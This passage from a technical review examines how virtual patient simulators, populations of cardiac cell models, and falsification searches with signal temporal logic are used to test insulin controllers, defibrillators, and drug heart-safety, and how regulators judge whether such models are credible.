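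Screening makes the cohort more believable but less useful for finding rare dangers. The carbohydrate rule removes the patients most sensitive to insulin, and the distance rule removes about one draw in 20 for being unusual, although some real people are unusual too. Even without screening, 300 virtual patients are a sample rather than an over-approximation.

### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the FDA accepted the virtual patients for preclinical testing, which comes before any trial in people. The cohort had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, argue that a large simulated cohort represents the differences between patients better than a small group of animals. In April 2008 the FDA allowed these researchers to begin a clinical trial of their own controller on the basis of simulation alone.

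Kovatchev and colleagues write that it would be premature to claim an FDA approval label for the simulator, and that simulation cannot replace clinical trials because good results in virtual patients do not guarantee good results in real ones. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA's acceptance covered only single meals. Later authors have often described the simulator less carefully. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, for example, calls the simulator "the only FDA-approved simulator".

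The simulator takes under two seconds to simulate a day of closed-loop control for one patient, according to the review *Diabetes Technology*, so simulating a day for all 300 patients takes ten minutes at most. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used it.

Engineers can also use virtual patients for tests that would be unethical in people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir into the patient. Starting from a blood glucose of 110 mg/dl, a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity reached 90 mg/dl after 27.5 minutes and 70 after 37.5. A patient with very low sensitivity took over an hour and a half to reach 90 and over two hours to reach 70. Like t_crit in the opioid interlock, these times show how long a safety system has to detect the fault.

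The simulator also imitates the glucose sensor, including calibration errors, noise and the delay between glucose changes in the blood and in the fluid under the skin. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 67% of simulated errors and 69% of real ones were within 10 mg/dl, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions. Their noise model makes successive errors depend on one another, but the comparison ignored the order of the errors, so it could not show whether bad readings cluster as they do in real sensors.

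### When glucose falls too low

The 2008 version was least accurate where the danger is greatest. Closed-loop trials showed much more hypoglycaemia than the simulator had, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014), in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, report. In real patients, insulin's effect paradoxically grows stronger once glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version therefore multiplies X in the uptake equation by

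1 + r₁ × risk

Here r₁ is a parameter that differs between patients. The risk is zero when glucose is at or above its resting level, rises as glucose falls, and stops rising at 60 mg/dl.

The 2013 version also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when blood glucose falls. This response weakens over years of diabetes, so the researchers assigned each virtual patient a number of years with the disease, using statistics on the age at which people develop it.

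To check the new account of insulin's effect, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from an experiment that lowered the glucose of 32 people with type 1 diabetes by 1 mg/dl a minute until it reached 50 mg/dl. The experiment had not used tracers, so the team had to add the risk term to the minimal model instead of the full one. They fitted this model to the measurements above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. The real levels were higher than predicted, which the team had expected because the minimal model leaves out glucagon and the body's other defences against low glucose. But a model that exaggerated insulin's effect would also predict levels that are too low, so the result only weakly supports the new term.

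The glucagon parameters came from a separate study of non-diabetic people. Visentin notes that the simulator therefore treats these parameters as uncorrelated with the older ones. If people who are very sensitive to insulin also tend to have a weak glucagon response, the cohort contains too few patients with both traits.

### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

In the 2008 and 2013 versions, a virtual patient's parameters never change, so the same meal with the same insulin produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues warn that simulations of several meals "would not be realistic" for this reason. An artificial pancreas works day and night, so the accepted use covered only a small part of what it does.

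To measure within-patient variability, researchers at the Mayo Clinic gave 20 people with type 1 diabetes identical meals, each with 50 grams of carbohydrate, at breakfast, lunch and dinner, and tracked the glucose with tracers. Insulin sensitivity was lower at breakfast on average, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small and varied group. In *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity* (2015), Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues sorted the participants into seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, estimated how common each was, and assigned one to every virtual patient.

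The seven patterns come from only 20 people, so at least one must be based on two people or fewer. If two of the 20 show a pattern, its true share of the population could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Using the patterns is still more realistic than assuming no variation.

Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) presented a version with this daily variation, and with the rise in glucose that many patients have during the night, in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. They extend the simulator's claimed range from one meal to one day, which still does not cover a controller that adapts to its wearer over weeks. Not everybody uses the newest version. The designers of a glucose biosensor tested it on a commercial edition with 33 virtual patients and no daily variation, and acknowledge in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in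 Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* that this limits what their simulations of several meals can show.

### Comparisons with real patients

Before the FDA's decision, the developers had checked that the virtual cohort reproduced the spread of insulin responses in real patients, and glucose curves from children and adults in earlier studies. Even so, Visentin writes that nobody had validated the simulator against clinical trial data from people with type 1 diabetes when his project began. He describes three comparisons:

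| People with type 1 diabetes | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Two 22-hour hospital stays with dinner and breakfast, giving 96 glucose curves after meals | The virtual adults of the 2013 version were representative of the real ones |
| 47 | Three 23-hour stays at six European centres, with dinner, breakfast and lunch | The model fitted well if absorption and insulin sensitivity could change between meals |
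| 20 | The Mayo Clinic study of identical meals | Simulated glucose, like real glucose, was highest at breakfast |

In the comparison with 24 people, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin as each real patient and looked for the one whose glucose curve matched best. This was meant to test whether every real patient has a virtual counterpart, which is close to what we would need to know for a proof. But even if all 24 had a good match, up to about 12% of the population could still have none. A match over a few hours also does not show that the real and virtual patients would respond alike to a different dose. Visentin separately checked that the virtual group as a whole had similar results to the real one, for example in how often glucose went too high or too low.

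The researchers had only glucose and insulin measurements for the 47 people, too little to determine 26 parameters. Visentin therefore used a Bayesian method, which looks for parameter values that fit the data while staying close to a prior distribution, in this case the simulator's own. The fitted values were distributed much like the simulator's. This is reassuring but partly a result of the method, since estimates stay close to the prior where the data provide little information. The need for parameters that change between meals is stronger evidence, because it contradicted the simulator as it then stood.

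The comparison with 20 people is the least independent of the three, because the same people supplied the daily patterns. It shows that Visentin put the variation into the simulator correctly, but not that other patients vary the same way.

### What the virtual patients never do

The virtual patients do not exercise, although physical activity can lower glucose quickly. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate simulator that includes exercise. It is based on different glucose equations and on data from 20 patients who ate various meals and did aerobic exercise.

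The UVA/Padova equations also leave out illness and stress, and the only hormones they include are insulin and glucagon. Visentin mentions that cortisol, adrenaline and growth hormone affect glucose too, but calls their influence modest by comparison. That may be true on an ordinary day, but the body releases more cortisol and adrenaline during a fever or under stress, and both hormones raise glucose.

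In the equations, all the insulin the pump delivers reaches the tissue under the skin. In practice, the thin tube that carries it can become blocked or come loose. An engineer can simulate this by setting insulin delivery to zero, but has to decide how suddenly the flow stops and how long the fault goes unnoticed.

Food enters the model only as a quantity of carbohydrate at a time the tester chooses, so fat and protein have no effect. The tester also decides whether patients forget to announce a meal or misjudge its size. *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability* (Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino, 2020) adds realistic variation in meal size and timing to an extended version of the simulator that also represents how patients make treatment decisions.

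A simulator from Cambridge University has its own virtual patients, whose parameters vary between people and within each person. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes how researchers use it to test rare but harmful events such as lost sensor data, large calibration errors, failed communication and unannounced meals.

### Tuning and testing on the same patients

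Engineers who tune a controller on the 300 virtual patients and then test it on the same patients will probably overestimate its performance. The problem is worse for model-predictive controllers, which use their own patient model to forecast glucose and choose the dose. If that model is a simplified version of the simulator's equations, the controller's forecasts will be more accurate in simulation than in real patients.

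The early work was open to this objection because the team that built the simulator had also helped design the model-predictive controller it tested there. In one illustration, Kovatchev and colleagues compared a model-predictive controller with a simpler one, which gave too much insulin after meals and caused hypoglycaemia a few hours later. They acknowledged that the simpler controller might have done better with different settings.

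Their main reply is that simulation is meant to reject bad controllers before a clinical trial, and that a controller that fails even on familiar virtual patients should not be tested in one. The comparison gives some support for this use, because a similar simple controller had already caused low glucose after meals in real patients.

Testing on a simulator with different equations answers the objection more directly. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy* tests its controller this way on 99 virtual patients from the exercise simulator. It first estimates each patient's parameters for the controller's own model from simulated data, much as a doctor would have to with a real patient. In such a test, a controller can't succeed by exploiting a peculiarity of one set of equations, although it can still benefit from anything both simulators leave out.

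### A digital twin of one patient

A digital twin is a patient model fitted to one person's records of glucose, insulin and meals, whereas a virtual patient drawn from a distribution doesn't represent a specific person. A doctor or controller can use a twin to simulate what would have happened on the same day with a different dose. Resalat and colleagues also used twins to check their simulator. They made one for each of their 20 patients and compared how long the twin and the patient stayed within the target range.

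One way to build a twin is to start with an average model and add whatever correction makes its glucose curve match the recorded one. The program then replays the day with a new dose and the same correction. Researchers found that this works only within limits. Later methods instead adjust the person's insulin sensitivity and the way each meal is absorbed.

The limits exist because different explanations of the same day can predict different responses to a new dose. Suppose a patient starts at 240 mg/dl and takes 3 units of insulin. The average model predicts a fall of 40 mg/dl per unit, to 120, but the patient ends at 180. Two explanations fit this record exactly. The patient may have eaten an unrecorded snack that added 60 mg/dl, or each unit may lower this patient's glucose by only 20.

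If the doctor accepts the low-sensitivity explanation and wants the patient to end at 100 mg/dl, the twin's recommended dose is 7 units. But if the real cause was the snack, 7 units would bring the patient to 240 − 280 + 60 = 20 mg/dl, which could be fatal. In this example, a record of the same situation with a different dose could distinguish the two explanations. Records from closed-loop treatment are useful for this because the controller keeps changing the insulin rate.

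Real records rarely show whether a digital twin fitted to a patient's data correctly predicts the effect of a different insulin dose, because the patient can't repeat the same day with that dose. Researchers have therefore tested twins on days generated by the UVA/Padova simulator, where they can rerun the day with another dose and compare the result with the twin's prediction. This is a fair test of the fitting method, but the simulator leaves out the stress, illness and exercise that affect real patients.

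## Populations of heart models and the credibility of virtual patients

A model of a single heart cell, like a digital twin of a diabetes patient, can fit the recorded data for the wrong reason. At each heartbeat, charged particles flow through several kinds of channel in the cell's membrane and produce an action potential, a rise and fall in voltage that lasts a few tenths of a second. A laboratory can record the voltage but can rarely measure the strength of every kind of channel in the same cell. Modellers therefore used to average recordings from many hearts to build a model of one typical cell. *Computational modeling of cardiac electrophysiology and arrhythmogenesis*, a review, points out that the average may not represent any individual cell accurately.

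### Make thousands of cells and keep the plausible ones

Britton's thesis, *Combined experimental and computational investigation into inter-subject variability in cardiac electrophysiology* (2015), began with a model of a rabbit Purkinje cell, which belongs to the fast conduction network of the ventricles. It added variability in the usual way, by raising or lowering one parameter at a time by 30%. The simulated action potentials varied much less than those recorded from different rabbits.

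The population-of-models method, which Britton developed partly from ideas in neuroscience, has four steps:

1. Take one cell model and choose the parameters likely to differ between individuals. These are mainly conductances, which set how much current each kind of channel can carry.
2. Create thousands of candidates by changing all these parameters at once over a wide range.
3. Simulate every candidate under the conditions of the laboratory recordings.
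4. Discard any candidate whose behaviour falls outside the range recorded in real cells.

Britton, Bueno-Orovio and colleagues (2013), in *Experimentally calibrated population of models predicts and explains intersubject variability*, created 10,000 candidate models of the rabbit Purkinje cell and found that only 213 were consistent with recordings at three pacing rates. Several conductances in these models differed from the original model's values by up to 100%, so cells with very different channel conductances could all produce normal action potentials.

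The team then simulated dofetilide, a drug that blocks one potassium current and lengthens the action potential. The 213 models, selected using recordings made without the drug, correctly predicted how much the action potential lengthened at four concentrations, including the spread between cells. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the selection data. However, the test covered only one drug and one current, and a matching spread does not show that each real cell has a counterpart with the same channels.

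The method varies a model's parameters but keeps its equations, so a population built from one model cannot reveal whether a result depends on the choice of equations. Gemmell, Burrage and colleagues (2014), in *Population of Computational Rabbit-Specific Ventricular Action Potential Models*, varied six conductances in two models of the rabbit ventricle. If the two models disagree on a result, that result depends on the equations.

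### What a measured range leaves open

A range taken from a few animals is too narrow. Britton's thesis shows recordings from 12 rabbit hearts. On average, the lowest and highest of 12 randomly chosen values enclose about 85% of a population, so a filter based on them would reject about 15% of real rabbits on a single measurement. A filter based on the thesis's 62 human hearts would reject about 3% of people. Both filters would reject the extreme hearts, which a safety proof most needs to cover.

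The filter can also accept models that match no real cell. If it checks each measurement separately, it accepts a model with the longest action potential recorded at slow pacing and the shortest recorded at fast pacing, even if no real cell has both.

Accepting a model also does not show how common that kind of cell is. The glucose simulator draws virtual patients from a fitted distribution, so typical patients are common and unusual ones rare, but fitting such a distribution requires detailed measurements. Researchers with less data can instead weight the accepted models, or select among them, to match known statistics.

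If half the accepted models have long action potentials, compared with 20% of real cells, each of those models gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 1.6. If a drug disturbs 30% of the models with long action potentials and 5% of the others, weighting lowers the estimated share of disturbed cells from 17.5% to 10%. Bayesian calibration goes further and gives every set of parameter values a probability, based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Weighting corrects the mix of models only for the features that researchers have matched, and the response to a drug may depend on other features.

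### Identical recordings, different responses

In a toy model of a cell, the action potential lasts 3,000 milliseconds divided by the combined strength of two potassium currents, one rapid and one slow. Cell A has 8 units of rapid current and 2 of slow, and cell B has the reverse, so both action potentials last 300 milliseconds.

A drug now blocks three quarters of the rapid current. Cell A has 2 + 2 = 4 units left, and its action potential lengthens to 750 milliseconds, which would be dangerous. Cell B has 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 units left, and its action potential lengthens to only 353 milliseconds.

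Recording the duration more accurately before giving the drug would not help, because any two strengths that add up to 10 fit equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability. A modeller who fits a single set of values might choose cell B and conclude that the drug is safe. A population can include both cells and show that the data are not enough to determine whether it is.

A proof about a heart model with one fitted set of parameter values covers only one possible explanation of the data. Proving the result for a whole range of values avoids this limitation but includes combinations that no patient has. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, suggest that some unrealistic patients may be acceptable when the question is whether a device stays within safety limits.

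### Sixty-two drugs in simulated human cells

Some drugs can cause torsade de pointes, a fast ventricular rhythm that can be fatal. In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) tested 62 drugs on a population of 1,213 simulated human ventricular cells. To build the population, they varied nine conductances from zero to twice their usual values and kept the models that agreed with recordings from healthy hearts.

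The researchers simulated each drug at up to 100 times the highest concentration expected in treatment. The concentration of free drug in the blood can vary that much. For example, published estimates of the share of the heart drug amiodarone that binds to blood proteins range from 95.6% to 99.98%, which leaves between 4.4% and 0.02% free, a 220-fold difference. The researchers classified a drug as risky if even one model failed to return to its resting voltage normally.

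This test identified all 24 drugs with a known high risk and wrongly flagged two of the 25 considered safe, an accuracy of 96%. Both false alarms occurred only at the highest concentration, and both drugs are known to harm the heart in overdose. The test missed five of the 13 drugs with a possible or conditional risk, which lowered the overall accuracy to 89%. The same test was right for only 48% of the drugs when applied to the single average cell.

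All the models had looked normal before the drug. Those that failed tended to have weak potassium currents and strong calcium currents, which left them little spare capacity to end the action potential. Unlike those of cells A and B, the models' action potentials did not all have the same duration at the start, so a weak rapid current could itself be a sign of vulnerability.

Passini and colleagues compare their 89% accuracy with the 75% from a separate study of 64 compounds on isolated rabbit hearts. The two studies tested different lists of drugs, and a gap of 14 percentage points is only eight or nine drugs out of 62. The result also depends on the highest concentration tested, since a higher limit catches more risky drugs but may flag more safe ones. A later study of human Purkinje cells, *Cross clinical-experimental-computational qualification of in silico drug trials*, also reports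 better predictions than rabbit experiments. Simulation therefore looks like a reasonable replacement for some animal tests.

The results are much weaker as a guarantee. Dividing each of nine conductances into low, medium and high gives 19,683 combinations, 16 times the number of models. Many of these combinations would not produce a normal action potential, but a vulnerable one could still be missing from the population. The models also represent only single cells, while torsade de pointes is a rhythm of the whole heart.

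### Re-running a defibrillator trial

An implantable defibrillator gives a strong shock when the ventricles race dangerously. Its software has to distinguish this from a fast rhythm that starts in the atria, which usually needs no shock. The Rhythm ID Goes Head-to-head Trial (RIGHT) followed 2,187 patients between 2005 and 2010 to compare the software in Boston Scientific's Vitality 2 with Medtronic's. The organisers expected Vitality 2 to give fewer inappropriate shocks, but it gave more.

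The Pennsylvania group asked whether simulation could have predicted this. A defibrillator responds only to electrograms, the electrical signals that its leads pick up, so the group could use its existing heart model of nodes and conduction paths without simulating ion channels. Mangharam (2018), in *Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices*, describes a cohort of 600 hearts for each of 19 heart conditions. These produced 11,400 electrograms, which the group fed to models of both devices. The estimated rates of inappropriate treatment changed considerably as the group matched the cohort to more of the published data:

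| Cohort | Vitality 2 | Medtronic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without published heart-rate statistics | 10.0% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Simulated, with heart-rate statistics available before RIGHT | 33.2% | 15.6% | 2.1 |
| Simulated, also with the mix of heart conditions found in RIGHT | 45.6% | 23.1% | 2.0 |
| Real patients in RIGHT | 62.2% | 45.9% | 1.4 |

The heart-rate statistics probably mattered so much because they made the atrial rhythms faster, and a faster atrial rhythm is easier to mistake for a ventricular one. The atrial rhythms averaged about 96 beats a minute in the group's original recordings and 123 in the matched cohort.

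Abbas, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices*, claim that the trial's failed outcome could have been predicted. The table supports this for the direction of the result, since Vitality 2 did worse in every version, but all the simulations exaggerated the relative difference between the devices. The closest one used information from RIGHT itself, and the group knew the real result when it built these cohorts.

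The simulated and real trials measured different things. RIGHT recorded the time until a patient's first inappropriate treatment, while the simulation counted how many 50-second electrograms led to one. Mangharam converts the simulated rates into a hazard ratio of 1.30, which compares how quickly the two groups of patients receive such a treatment. The paper gives the ratio in RIGHT as 1.63, but elsewhere puts the increase in risk at 34%. The simulated ratio is close to the 34% figure but well below 1.63.

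### Credible for what?

An error in a patient model may be harmless for one decision and dangerous for another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built its 2018 standard, ASME V&V 40, on this idea. Engineers first state the question of interest, such as whether an opioid pump stops in time when its network fails. They then define the model's context of use, meaning its role in answering that question and the other evidence that will support the answer.

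Next they assess model risk, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a harmful decision. This risk depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence and how serious a mistake would be. A model needs more supporting evidence when the risk is higher. For example, a model of opioid response carries little risk if it only helps doctors choose alarm thresholds for a trial in which a nurse watches every patient, but the risk is high if the model is the main evidence that patients can go unwatched.

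The standard has 23 credibility factors, and engineers set a goal for each. For the number of samples in a validation test, for example, they can choose one, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. Other factors concern applicability, or how relevant the tests are to the context of use. A model that matches healthy volunteers during a one-hour infusion may not apply to elderly patients who receive opioids and extra oxygen for a day after surgery.

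FDA's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) extends this approach to more kinds of evidence. FDA wrote this nonbinding guidance because submissions often gave no clear reason to consider a model credible for its purpose. FDA distinguishes calibration from validation, so the match between the 213 rabbit cells and the recordings used to select them counts as calibration, and the dofetilide prediction counts as validation.

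Pathmanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, consider it especially powerful to validate each virtual patient against the person it represents. In one project, researchers fitted seven models of the left atrium to patients' responses to one pacing pattern, then tested them against the same patients' responses to another. Researchers cannot validate most cohorts this way, because the virtual patients do not represent specific people or the fitting used all the data.

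The alternative is to compare the whole virtual cohort with a population of real patients. Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that a match may be the "right answer for the wrong reason", because errors in different parts of a simulation can cancel, so they want researchers to validate the parts as well. The defibrillator cohort's overall rates, for example, depended heavily on which heart rates and conditions the group included.

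### What a proof does not supply

In V&V 40, verification means checking that the code solves its equations accurately, and validation means comparing the results with the real world. A formal proof can strengthen verification but provides no validation, so the manufacturer still has to show that the patient model fits real patients and that the supporting measurements come from comparable people and doses.

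A proof can increase the evidence needed to support the patient model. If a manufacturer uses the proof to justify skipping an animal study or a clinical trial, the model has more influence on the decision, so the model risk rises.

V&V 40 and the FDA guidance leave these questions to judgement. FDA does not specify how much credibility a submission needs. In *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), a presentation on the guidance, Pathmanathan calls the final assessment of adequacy a "subjective decision" based on the evidence and on engineering and clinical judgement. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same theorem and disagree about whether the device is safe enough to test on people.

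### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tried the framework on specific products. A 2026 case study, *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, uses one mechanical model in two contexts: determining whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, makes a plate perform worse than the existing design, and predicting the performance of new shapes. Evidence sufficient for the comparison may be insufficient for the prediction, even though the equations are the same.

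*Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta*, a 2025 study of a model fitted to individual patients' enlarged aortas, adds that regulators regard digital twins that guide treatment as medical devices in their own right, so developers must get the accuracy of the twins' predictions certified. For drugs, the 2026 review *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* describes rapid progress in simulating the risk of torsade de pointes. Researchers still use several measures of that risk, including the abnormalities that Passini and colleagues counted.

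The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or physiology but excludes those that only learn patterns from data. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft that applies a similar framework, including context of use and model risk, to AI models used in developing drugs and biological products. It was still a draft in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Guidance* (2026), a vendor's guide. Neither FDA document covers a machine-learned patient model used to test a pacemaker or an insulin pump.

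## Searching for failures of artificial pancreas controllers

Engineers usually test an insulin controller by giving every virtual patient the same schedule of meals and measuring how long each patient's glucose stays in range. These tests may not include a dangerous combination of a late snack, a badly timed dose and a misleading sensor reading. Falsification is a search for such combinations. A program repeatedly simulates the controller and patient, and an optimiser chooses each new scenario to bring the system closer to violating its specification.

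### Too many nights to check

UPPAAL could check the pacemaker models by grouping their clock values, but glucose models are harder to check. The meal model in the main falsification studies has ten continuously changing quantities and nonlinear equations, and the controller reads a sensor every few minutes all night. Even if each of 120 readings could only be correct, 20 mg/dl too high or 20 mg/dl too low, one night would have more than 10⁵⁷ possible patterns of error.

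Some tools calculate how whole sets of states evolve at once. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, a review by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019), reported that these tools could handle large linear models but that nonlinear ones were still a research problem. Proof attempts have therefore concentrated on simple controllers. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) studied one that only switches between preset insulin rates as glucose moves from one range to another. A simulator can run a controller's real code without analysing it, but each run covers only one possible night.

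### Giving each night a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines comparisons such as G ≥ 70 with "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can be restricted to a time interval. For example, always[100, 700] (G ≥ 70) means that glucose (G) stays at or above 70 mg/dl from minute 100 to minute 700.

A yes or no gives an optimiser little help, because nights with lowest glucose values of 71 and 130 both pass. Robustness replaces that answer with a number, which for this requirement is the smallest value of G − 70 during the interval. The two nights score 1 and 60, and a night on which glucose dips to 62 scores −8. The score is also a margin. If glucose on another night always stays within 8 mg/dl of the failing night's curve, the other night fails too.

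Longer requirements follow a few rules:

- "always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest;
- "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher;
- "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose glucose (G) must never stay at or below 70 for 150 minutes straight. The score of each 150-minute stretch is the highest value of G − 70 within it, and the night's score is the lowest of these. If glucose stays at or below 65 throughout one stretch, the night's score is −5 or less.

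Scores can mislead when a requirement mixes units. "If glucose is at or below 90, the pump delivers nothing" means that either glucose G is above 90 or the insulin rate u is zero, so the score is the higher of G − 90 and −u. With glucose at 60 and insulin flowing at 0.1 units an hour, the score is −0.1, which looks like a trivial violation even though the patient's glucose is already dangerously low. Engineers can rescale the units, but they must then decide how many milligrams of glucose are as bad as one unit of insulin.

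### The search loop

S-TaLiRo, an open-source tool for MATLAB, searches in four steps:

1. An optimiser picks the inputs, such as meal times, meal sizes, insulin doses and the sensor error at each reading. Engineers can also let it pick the patient's parameters.
2. A simulator runs the controller and patient through the night.
3. The tool calculates the robustness of the result.
4. If the score is negative, the tool reports a violation. Otherwise the optimiser picks new inputs, and the loop continues until it reaches a set limit.

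Simulated annealing, one optimiser, makes small changes to the inputs and keeps those that lower the score, but sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local minimum. Another, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of scenarios at random, then draws the next batch from around the lowest-scoring ones. Uniform random sampling doesn't use the scores to choose scenarios. None of these methods is certain to find the lowest score, so users often run several in parallel.

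Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos applied this kind of search to ordinary insulin pumps in 2012. Wearers of these pumps decide their own doses, so the simulated risks came largely from how people use the pumps. Later studies added an automatic controller.

### Requirements that a controller can meet

A requirement that glucose never fall below 70 mg/dl cannot separate good controllers from bad ones, because every controller fails it. Suppose a wearer announces a meal of 80 grams of carbohydrate but eats only 30. At one unit per 10 grams, the wearer gets 8 units of insulin instead of 3. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl, the extra 5 units lower it by 200 mg/dl. A controller can stop further insulin, but it cannot remove what the pump has already delivered.

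Kushner and colleagues therefore tie each requirement to a usage scenario that limits the size and timing of meals, the doses, and the errors in what the wearer announces. Narrower limits make the requirement easier to meet, but the result covers fewer real evenings.

Other requirements concern how the controller responds to low glucose. In one example from the review, the pump must stop whenever glucose falls to 70 or below, and stay off until glucose has remained above 70 for ten minutes. This rule may need an exception, because too long without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Some controllers therefore limit how long they keep the pump off.

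A requirement can also limit how long an episode of low blood glucose lasts, but one that forbids 150 continuous minutes below 70 mg/dL would still allow three 50-minute episodes separated by ten-minute recoveries. The infusion pump alarm that counted only consecutive minutes had the same weakness. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) addresses this problem by adding up the time a condition holds within a window, and applies the method, using three- and six-hour windows, to an artificial pancreas.

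None of these requirements covers the connections between the parts. If the pump fails to report a dose the wearer gave by hand, the controller underestimates the active insulin and may give more. Kushner and colleagues know only anecdotally of adverse events from faulty connections in past clinical trials. A search that connects the controller directly to a simulated pump will miss such a fault unless the engineer includes lost messages among the inputs.

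### A PID controller overnight

Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, tested a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Every five minutes it calculates an insulin rate:

r = K_p(G − 100) + K_i E + K_d D − γ·IOB

G is the glucose reading, E is its accumulated difference from the target of 100 mg/dl, and D is its rate of change. IOB (insulin on board) is the delivered insulin that is still active. K_p, K_i, K_d and γ are adjustable settings. The pump delivers r up to a maximum, or nothing if r is negative. The team wrote the controller from published descriptions of a design that also underlies the Medtronic 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016.

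The simulated patient eats dinner between 7 and 8 pm and may have a snack between 10 pm and midnight. S-TaLiRo chose the meals, the doses and a sensor error of up to 20 mg/dl at each reading, about 130 numbers in all. The list did not include the patient's own parameters. The search produced these results, with glucose in mg/dl:

| Requirement | Result | Worst night reported | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
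| Never below 70 | No violation found | Lowest level about 75 | 3,200 s |
| Never above 350 | Violated | Peak of 472 | Under 5 s |
| No insulin at or below 90 | Violated | Not given | 90 s |
| No higher than 200 around waking | No violation found | 180 | 3,500 s |
| Never above 240 for 3 hours on end | Violated | Not given | 3 s |
| Never at or below 70 for 150 minutes on end | No violation found | At or below 85 for 150 minutes | 3,550 s |

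The controller appears to prevent low glucose well and high glucose poorly, but the input ranges may explain much of this. The published range for meal doses stops at 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, or 1.5 units for the largest dinner of 150 grams. An adult at the UVA/Padova simulator's limit of 30 grams per unit would need 5 units for the same dinner. Unless the range is a misprint, every simulated patient took far too little insulin with meals. This made high glucose easy to find, and the search included no normal dinner doses, let alone excessive ones.

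The violation at or below 90 also follows largely from the set-up. The controller's target is 100, and the sensor may read 20 too high. When the true level is 85, the reading can be 105, and the controller may respond with insulin. The requirement therefore tests the sensor and controller together, and an engineer who wanted to test the controller alone would have to state the requirement in terms of the reading.

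### Software from a clinical trial

In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System* (2017), Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues tested the actual software, about 900 lines of MATLAB, of a controller that was in clinical trials. The team included Cameron and Bequette, who had worked on the original design. The software uses a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the prediction is 80 mg/dl or less, the controller shuts off the pump, within limits on the total shutoff time. If it is 150 mg/dl or more, the controller can add insulin. An earlier version that could only shut off the pump had already gone through a 45-patient trial.

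The search covered 127 inputs, of which 120 were sensor errors. Meal doses now had a much more realistic range, from 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram, but the search again left out the patient's parameters. The team sampled inputs uniformly at random because simulated annealing had been less effective, possibly due to the large number of inputs. They therefore used robustness to recognise and rank violations, but not to guide the search.

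It found violations of eight of the ten properties. Three of them concerned low glucose:

- The pump resumed its background rate while glucose was at or below 70, although the shutoff limits had not been reached. The search found five cases in about two hours.
- The pump was off for less than 70% of the time that glucose was low. In the worst case, it was off for less than half of it.
- The controller added insulin and then shut off the pump within 30 minutes. The team regards this as a clue to how the rules interact, not as a safety failure.

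One simulated night violated all three properties about high glucose. Sensor errors made the controller shut off the pump for five minutes while glucose was near 400. Glucose was above 180 for about 95% of the simulation and above 300 for more than three hours. Separately from the sensor errors, the patient had taken too little insulin with the meal, and the controller did not add enough to make up for it, which caused the prolonged high.

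The last two types of violation were found by running the same evening with and without the controller, which is impossible with a real patient. In two cases the controller drove the patient into hypoglycaemia, although glucose would have stayed above 80 without it. In eight cases it cut the time in range by more than 30%.

The earlier insulin controller, like the opioid interlock, could only withhold the drug. Assuming that less insulin never lowers blood glucose, it therefore could not cause additional episodes of low blood glucose. That argument no longer applied once the designers allowed the controller to add insulin.

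The search found no violations of two properties. In 750 simulations over seven and a half hours, the controller never added insulin when glucose was at or below 80, though it briefly did so at about 90. In about 700 simulations, it never drove glucose above 300 on a night when glucose would have stayed below 180 without control.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest making the filter less sensitive to noise and requiring glucose to pass a threshold before the pump resumes or adds insulin. They wanted to estimate how likely each violation was before changing the software, and they do not report making these changes.

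### Defect, implausible input or implausible patient

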